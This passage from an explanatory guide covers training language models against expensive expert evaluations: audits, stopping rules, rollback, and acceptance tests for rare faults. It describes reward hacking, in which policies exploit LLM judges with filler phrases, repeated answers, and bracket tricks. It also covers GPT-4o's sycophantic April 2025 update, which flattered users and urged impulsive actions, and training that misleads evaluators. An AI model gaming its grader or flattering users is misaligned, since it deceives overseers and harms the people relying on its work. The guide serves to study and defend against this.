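This is probably because many rules fit the same scores. If the expert gives long, careful bus reports an 8 and short, careless ones a 4, a grader can predict her scores from length alone, but that rule fails when the policy writes long, careless reports. A written comment such as "the savings come from buses that drove twice as far" gives the reason for the low score, and the grader can check for the same fault in a report of any length.

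The experiment doesn't completely isolate this effect. The grader trained on written assessments also writes one before it gives a score, while the other outputs a number directly, so some of the advantage may come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the training feedback. But the content of the feedback probably mattered too, since the expert's comments worked just as well without the scores.

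Each method had only one or two runs. Runs of the same method differed little compared with runs of different methods, but exactly when over-optimisation began varied from run to run. The stopping point from one run is therefore a poor guide to when to stop the next.

### Can a few evaluations identify the true reward?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a few evaluations hold enough information to determine the true reward. If he is right, semi-supervised reinforcement learning needs something more, even in principle.

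An expert's score carries little information. Suppose the true quality of drafts has a standard deviation of 2 and the expert's scoring error has a standard deviation of 1. Each score then provides about 1.16 bits of information about the draft, and 100 scores provide about 116 bits. Choosing the best of 20 rubrics takes only 4.3 bits, but learning from scratch what makes a research report good would take far more than 116.

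Ye and Benton's results answer part of the objection. Their graders gave grades that already correlated with the expert's before any feedback, so the evaluations only had to correct a rough idea of quality, which takes less information than creating one. Written reasons also provided information that the scores lacked.

However, the most economical fine-tuning run began with 3,000 evaluations, which would cost the company $1.2 million. That is far fewer than 100,000 but more than "a few". The expert was also a language model, and a smaller language model may learn its preferences more easily than a person's. Haiku and Opus also come from the same developer, which may partly explain why Haiku's unmodified grader did so well.

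A high score on the expert's scale also doesn't prove that the grader has identified what the expert wants, because a grader could recover most of the average gain without learning to detect a rare but disastrous error. Shah's objection remains strongest for such errors and for budgets of around 100 reviews.

### Occasional true answers

Some tasks have a few questions with known answers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether these can stabilise training. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved school maths problems. It also served as the evaluator, using its current weights to answer the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

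Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as with rewards based on the true answers. When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Solutions filled with empty phrases, such as a claim that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. Averaging the judgments of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the policy learned phrases that most of them accepted.

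Rentschler and Roberts then showed the evaluator the true answer for a fraction of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer training with 10% of the answers and declined only slightly with 1%. They suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. Because the evaluator and the policy shared their weights, training on those problems may also have improved the evaluator, so a separate, fixed grader might need more known answers.

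In maths, one known answer is enough to check every solution to a problem, whereas an expert review covers only one draft. If the company's policy writes eight drafts per question, reviewing every draft for 1% of its questions (125 questions, 1,000 drafts) would cost $400,000. A cheaper substitute for a known answer would be a short key, written by the expert, listing the facts and considerations a good report must include. At an hour each, keys for those 125 questions would cost $12,500. Nobody has shown that such keys would work as well as exact answers, and they would catch only the faults that the expert anticipates.

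### Penalising steep gradients

A policy can exploit a weak judge even when the judge has the correct answer. In one experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), a small LLM judge was given the correct answer to every maths problem. The policy still learned to exploit it by adding large numbers of brackets and invented formatting tags.

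Their remedy is based on the idea that such tricks are narrow peaks in the proxy reward. For example, a wrong answer may get a top score with one exact pattern of brackets but not with a slightly different one. Near a narrow peak, small changes to the policy's weights cause large changes in the average reward, so the gradient is large. Gradient regularisation subtracts a penalty proportional to the gradient's squared length, which steers training towards broader regions where the score depends less on such details.

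| Task and size of policy | Before training | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 1.5 billion parameters | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Following instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths with an LLM judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths with an LLM judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
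| Maths with a program checking answers, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

The first two rows show win rates against reference responses, and the others show accuracy. The method adds little training time. In one set of experiments, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

A rise in the gradient's length can also be a warning sign, because the length rose when the policy began to exploit the LLM judge. The training software already calculates the gradient, so monitoring its length adds almost no computation.

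Ackermann and colleagues caution that the method could favour broad but wrong regions, and that the warning would then be misleading. This could realistically happen in the running example. If the grader consistently prefers confident drafts, a wide range of overconfident drafts will get high grades, and small changes in wording won't affect the grades much. The experiments used small models, and the same model supplied the training preferences and judged the instruction-following results.

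### Rules for the running example

Suppose the company has chosen its grader and still has the full $40,000 for reviews (the figures in this plan are illustrative). Each training step uses 64 drafts, eight for each of eight questions, so 100,000 drafts last about 1,560 steps. Ye and Benton's schedule of 100 expert judgments every 50 steps would require 3,100 reviews and cost $1.24 million, which is 31 times the company's budget.

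| Use | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audits after 200, 400, 800 and 1,560 steps | 64 | $25,600 |
| One unscheduled audit | 16 | $6,400 |
| Final judgment of the trained policy | 20 | $8,000 |

**Audit frequency.** The number of steps roughly doubles from one audit to the next. If Gao and colleagues' formula holds and the peak lies between two audits, the better of the two checkpoints has at least 94% of the maximum gain. Auditing more often would add little and leave fewer reviews for each audit. But real declines can be more sudden than the formula suggests, so the company also monitors cheap signals every 50 steps: the average length of drafts, their similarity to one another, the gradient norm, and scores from a second grader built on a different model. Scoring 100 drafts with the second grader costs about $4.

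A sudden change in these signals triggers the unscheduled audit. Scheduled audits always go ahead, even when the signals are normal, because a fault that both graders miss may leave all the signals unchanged. The reward must also exclude the second grader's scores, because they no longer provide an independent check once the policy trains on them.

**Stopping.** In each audit, the expert reviews two drafts on each of eight questions, one from the new checkpoint and one from the best checkpoint so far, without knowing which is which. If scores for drafts on the same question have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average difference has a standard error of 0.75. The company stops training if the new checkpoint's average score is more than 0.75 points lower. This rule would wrongly stop training 16% of the time when quality had not changed. It would catch a fall of 1.5 points 84% of the time,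 but a fall of 0.75 points only half the time.

The comparison checkpoint stays the same until a later one scores higher. If the company always compared with the previous audit, quality could fall by half a point each time without triggering the rule.

The expert's notes can reveal a problem before the average does. A fault that affects 30% of new drafts has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one of the eight she reads. If the fault is serious, the company should investigate even when the average looks fine.

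**Rollback.** Suppose that at step 800 the new drafts average 5.1 and those from step 400 average 6.4. The grader rates the new draft higher for seven of the eight questions. The expert's notes show that five of the new drafts state a saving without mentioning how far the buses in the study drove. The company stops training and adds a line about this to the rubric.

Continuing from step 800 would be risky, because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. The company has saved a copy of the policy and 100 of its drafts every 50 steps, so it can grade all 1,600 drafts with the new rubric for $64. The results suggest that the fault began to spread around step 350, too late for the audit at step 400 to show it clearly. The company therefore goes back to the copy from step 300.

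Before training resumes, the expert uses the 16 reserved reviews to compare eight new pairs of drafts, and the company checks whether the revised grader ranks each pair the same way. A grader that ranked at random would match the expert on seven or more pairs only 3.5% of the time, so seven is a reasonable requirement. If the grader passes, training continues and the next audit comes after 200 more steps. If it fails, the company ends training and keeps the best checkpoint the expert has audited.

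## Judging the trained system by the expensive standard

When training ends, the company has to decide whether the policy's reports are good enough to send to clients. It can't rely on the audits for this because it used them to choose which checkpoint to keep. The chosen checkpoint's audit score is therefore probably too high, just as a grader's score is when the company picks the best of many. The company needs an acceptance test, a set of expensive evaluations that played no part in training.

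### The acceptance test

Suppose the test consists of 20 eight-hour reviews at $800 each (all figures illustrative). It would cost $16,000, twice the training plan's budget for the final judgment.

The questions must be new, because the policy has practised on its training questions and the company has revised the rubric to suit the questions in its audits. Good results on either set are weak evidence about the next client's question. The best questions are ones that clients actually asked, in their usual format. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, observe that most pre-release tests cover too little, don't represent real use and are generally recognisable as tests. A policy that can recognise a test may behave differently with clients.

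The evaluators must be people whose judgments did not shape the grader. If the expert who helped write the rubric is wrong about how far the buses can travel in winter, the grader will contain the same error. Training will then produce more drafts that rely on the error, and the same expert will approve them in the final test. An expert who has run buses in a cold city would notice the error in the first such draft she read.

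The time limit must be longer than in training. The company kept checkpoints whose faults did not turn up within four hours, so the remaining faults are more likely to take longer to find. Evaluators can also record a verdict after four hours, which repeats the earlier time test on the trained policy's drafts. If several verdicts are worse at eight hours than at four, the audit scores were probably too high.

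The company must also set the passing threshold before anyone reads a draft, because people who have spent months on the training will be tempted to call a fault minor or a question unfair once they see the results. For example, the policy might pass if its average score is at least 6 and none of the 20 drafts contains a serious fault, meaning an error that would lead the client to a worse decision.

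If scores have a standard deviation of 2, a policy with a true average of 7 would reach the required average about 99% of the time, and one with a true average of 5 only about 1% of the time. The test is much weaker at detecting serious faults. If 5% of a policy's drafts have serious faults, there is a 36% chance that none will appear in 20 reviews. If 10% have them, the chance is 12%. If the company makes a trivial change after each failure and tests again, the 10% policy has a 48% chance of at least one clean result in five attempts. The company should therefore also decide beforehand how many attempts it will allow.

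### What clean reviews can establish

If a fraction p of drafts have a serious fault and experts review n random drafts, the chance that they find no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming they recognise every serious fault. If they find none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, since at any higher rate they would have found a fault more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

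| Reviews without a serious fault | The true rate may still be | Cost at $400 a review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | $8,000 |
| 100 | 3% | $40,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $120,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1.2 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | $120 million |

Even if the company spent its entire review budget on this question, it couldn't tell whether 3 in 100 reports contain a serious fault or none do.

These bounds are too optimistic if experts miss some faults. If they find only six in ten of the faults the company plants, 100 clean reviews are compatible with a fault rate as high as 5%, and bounding the rate at 0.1% requires 5,000 reviews, which cost $2 million.

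### Rare faults with high stakes

If the company sells 10,000 reports a year and one in 1,000 contains an error that costs a client $1 million, clients would lose $10 million a year. Yet a review of 100 randomly chosen reports would have a 90% chance of finding none of these errors.

When the stakes are this high, reviewing every report before it reaches the client can be cheaper than proving the policy is safe. If the review catches 60% of these errors, it prevents an expected loss of $600 and costs $400. For a report about a $10,000 purchase, the same review would prevent an expected loss of at most $6, so the company has to rely on the policy.

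A targeted test can bound the rate of one particular fault much more tightly. The company could write 20 questions for which the best-known study covers a different situation from the client's, as in the bus report. The checker knows where to look, so each check takes 15 minutes and the whole test costs $500. If the policy handles all 20 correctly, its error rate on such questions is probably below 14%. If only one client question in 300 is of this kind, the fault affects fewer than about one report in 2,000. The company would need more than 6,000 random reviews to establish that. But the test covers only a fault that somebody thought of, and its result depends on the estimate of one in 300 and on the invented questions being as hard as real ones.

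*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also breaks a small probability into larger ones. The method sends random prompts to a model, scores how severe each response is, and keeps the worst ones. It then varies the prompts behind them, accepts only variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeats. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, for instance, the final level of severity has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Each stage only has to estimate a probability of a tenth, which takes far fewer samples.

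The researchers could find severe behaviour and estimate its probability with as few as 200 evaluations. They tested 10 open-weight models for extremely long and extremely repetitive responses, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for extremely long ones. A program can measure both faults at almost no cost. The prompts came from a mathematical construction, so the researchers warn against treating the probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

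Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of test queries to the much larger number a deployed model receives. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a given behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Their method could predict behaviour across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, for example from 1,000 test queries to a million real ones.

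Neither method solves the company's main difficulty, recognising the fault. If the automated grader can't detect a misread source, it will score the worst drafts as harmless at every stage. Even for faults that a program can recognise, finding realistic examples is hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of generating such examples. In that comparison, no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples the model until the behaviour appears and then fine-tunes the model on those samples. The baseline needs much more computation when the behaviour is very rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

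Simulating deployment from real conversations is more realistic than testing a model on invented questions. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, kept the opening of each one and had the new model write the next response. In tests with GPT-5 models, the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Williams and colleagues also found that public chat data gave informative estimates, so outside researchers could use the method without a developer's private records. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests. Eshra and colleagues point out that it loses precision when a behaviour is rare enough. The company could run last year's client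 requests through its new policy for the price of generating the drafts, but someone would still have to find the faults in them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can run several good tests and still release a bad model if it hasn't decided what to do when the tests disagree. OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic added a cheap signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher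 data. OpenAI believes that all these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how such changes can still do harm together. Suppose an agreeable but misleading response scores 0.4 points lower than an honest one on the primary signal, but 0.25 points higher on each of two new signals. Adding one new signal leaves the misleading response 0.15 points behind, so training still discourages it, but adding both puts it 0.1 points ahead, so training makes it more common.

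Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users. Some of the experienced staff who talked to the model were concerned about its changed tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the data and launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

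The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a rollback to the previous version on Monday that took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

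In that account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer one, it also committed to

- treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good
- adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- giving more weight to hands-on testing
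- sometimes letting volunteers try a model before its release.

OpenAI introduced the problem when it combined the reward signals, and the problem reached users because OpenAI then approved the model for launch. The A/B test relied on users' ratings, preferences and usage, which are closely related to the signal OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model trained to win users' approval will probably win it in the test too, so the result was weak evidence of quality. The testers' judgments were more independent, but OpenAI had no fixed rule for acting on their unease when deciding whether to launch.

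When an update feels odd to some testers, it is more practical to delay the launch while they look for the cause than to block every such update, which would stop many good ones. They could, for example, hold longer conversations in which the user is mistaken or upset. OpenAI's testers might not have found the cause even with more time. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements that separate the effects of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

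### When training exploits the evaluator

An acceptance test assumes that work is good if it satisfies careful evaluators. Christiano recognised that a powerful agent might find actions that exploit flaws in its reward. He hoped evaluators could prevent this by being smarter than the agent and having some access to its thinking.

In the discussion of his post, Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, objected that this helps only against an agent that is trying to exploit the evaluator. Training can also reinforce behavior that misleads the evaluator by accident, as discussed under evaluation design. In that case, an evaluator who reads the policy's reasoning will find no plan to mislead her, because the policy has none.

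Suppose that 1% of drafts share a harmless-looking feature that makes the expert score them a point too high, and the grader has learned the same mistake from her reviews. If each training step changes a draft's probability by a tenth of its current value times its advantage, the feature spreads to half the drafts in about 50 steps. The company's first audit comes after 200 steps, and the expert would still approve these drafts because she makes the same mistake.

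This kind of failure is almost impossible to rule out completely. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy "unhackable" if increasing its expected value can never reduce the expected true reward. They prove that when a policy can behave randomly, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

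A cleaning robot example from Skalse and colleagues can show why randomness matters. Suppose the owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the reward leaves out the kitchen. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom one day in ten, gets an average reward of 1.1 and cleans an average of 1.1 rooms a day. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen gets a reward of only 1 but cleans two rooms. An expert who neglects one consideration creates the same kind of gap between the reward and what the owner wants. The theorem proves that some change raises the reward while making the real outcome worse, but training may never find that change, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

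One reply to Dai was that many exploits rely on information the policy has and the evaluator lacks, so an evaluator with all of the policy's information would prevent them. Dai answered that eliminating one class of exploit isn't enough unless someone can list all the classes. He also argued that even a dumb training process can find flaws with enough computing power. In Wen and colleagues' study, for example, evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, but the model need not have intended to mislead them. In the running example, hiring different experts and giving them more time will expose mistakes that only the first expert makes, but not mistakes that the whole profession makes.

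Another suggestion was to inspect copies of the model saved during training. If an exploit takes at least a certain number of steps to develop, evaluators could examine the copies from that period, find where it began and retrain from an earlier point. They could repeatedly halve the range instead of inspecting every copy, so the company would need five checks for about 31 copies. At eight reviews per check, that would cost $16,000. But halving the range works only if the expert can recognise the fault in at least some of the copies.

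The suggestion also assumes that training changes the policy slowly and continuously. Dai doubted that this would remain true of future methods, and Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which over-optimisation set in suddenly. The researcher who proposed the inspections also conceded that it was still very unclear what evaluators should look for.

The same researcher suggested using oversight as a constraint. Evaluators would reject unacceptable models, but their judgments wouldn't be part of the reward, so training would have no acceptability score to raise. The acceptance test works this way, and each pass or fail gives training at most one bit of information to exploit. Some of the protection is lost when the company retrains after a failure and tests again, as the 48% chance in five attempts shows. A constraint also doesn't address flaws in the evaluations that do set the reward,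 which was Dai's worry. The researcher didn't favour the idea in the end, because he expected transparency to be so hard to achieve that training would need to reward it directly, and he doubted that a constraint would prevent much exploitation.

The discussion also raised the idea of limiting how hard the system optimises. A quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring share of outputs instead of always looking for the best one. If it picks from the top 1% of what the starting policy writes, no fault can become more than 100 times as common as it was. A fault in one draft out of 100,000 would affect at most one in 1,000. Dai was concerned that a quantiliser would perform worse, because it also passes up the best outputs.

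These measures make it less likely that training exploits the evaluator, but they can't prove that it hasn't. The company has to look at what happened to its clients to get evidence that doesn't depend on an evaluator's opinion. It could ask the bus company after a year how much fuel and electricity the new buses used, and compare the answer with the report's forecast. The answer comes too late to guide the training run, and unforeseeable events may cause a bad result. But if forecasts that passed review are too optimistic for client after client, the evaluators are probably making the same mistake each time.

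### Tracing a symptom to its cause

A symptom can have several causes, so the table gives the one to check first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Experts miss faults that the company planted | They lack the knowledge or the evidence to find them | Evaluation protocol |
| Verdicts often change when reviewers get more time | The time limit is too short for this policy's drafts | Evaluation time |
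| The grader agrees with the expert across all drafts, but training doesn't improve quality | It recognises easy questions but not the better draft for each question | Choice of proxy, using the within-prompt correlation |
| Drafts get shorter after a length penalty but contain more errors | The penalty strengthened another bias | Testing the corrected proxy |
| Each change works alone, but the combined update fails | The new signals together outweigh the main one | Weights of the reward signals |
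| The corrected average changes sharply because of one review | That draft had a very small chance of review | Choice of drafts to review |
| Reviewed drafts are much better than similar unreviewed ones | The policy can predict which drafts the expert will read | Choice of drafts to review |
| The grader's scores rise while the audit scores fall | Over-optimisation | Training loop: stop, roll back and repair the grader |
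| The policy passes the audits but fails the acceptance test | The audits were too short, or training exploited flaws in the original evaluators | Evaluation time and choice of evaluators |
| The data look good, but experienced testers are uneasy | The tests don't measure the fault | Acceptance test: delay the launch and investigate |
| The policy passes every test, but clients lose money | The evaluators share a blind spot, or the fault is too rare for the sample | Evaluation protocol, targeted tests and follow-up with clients |
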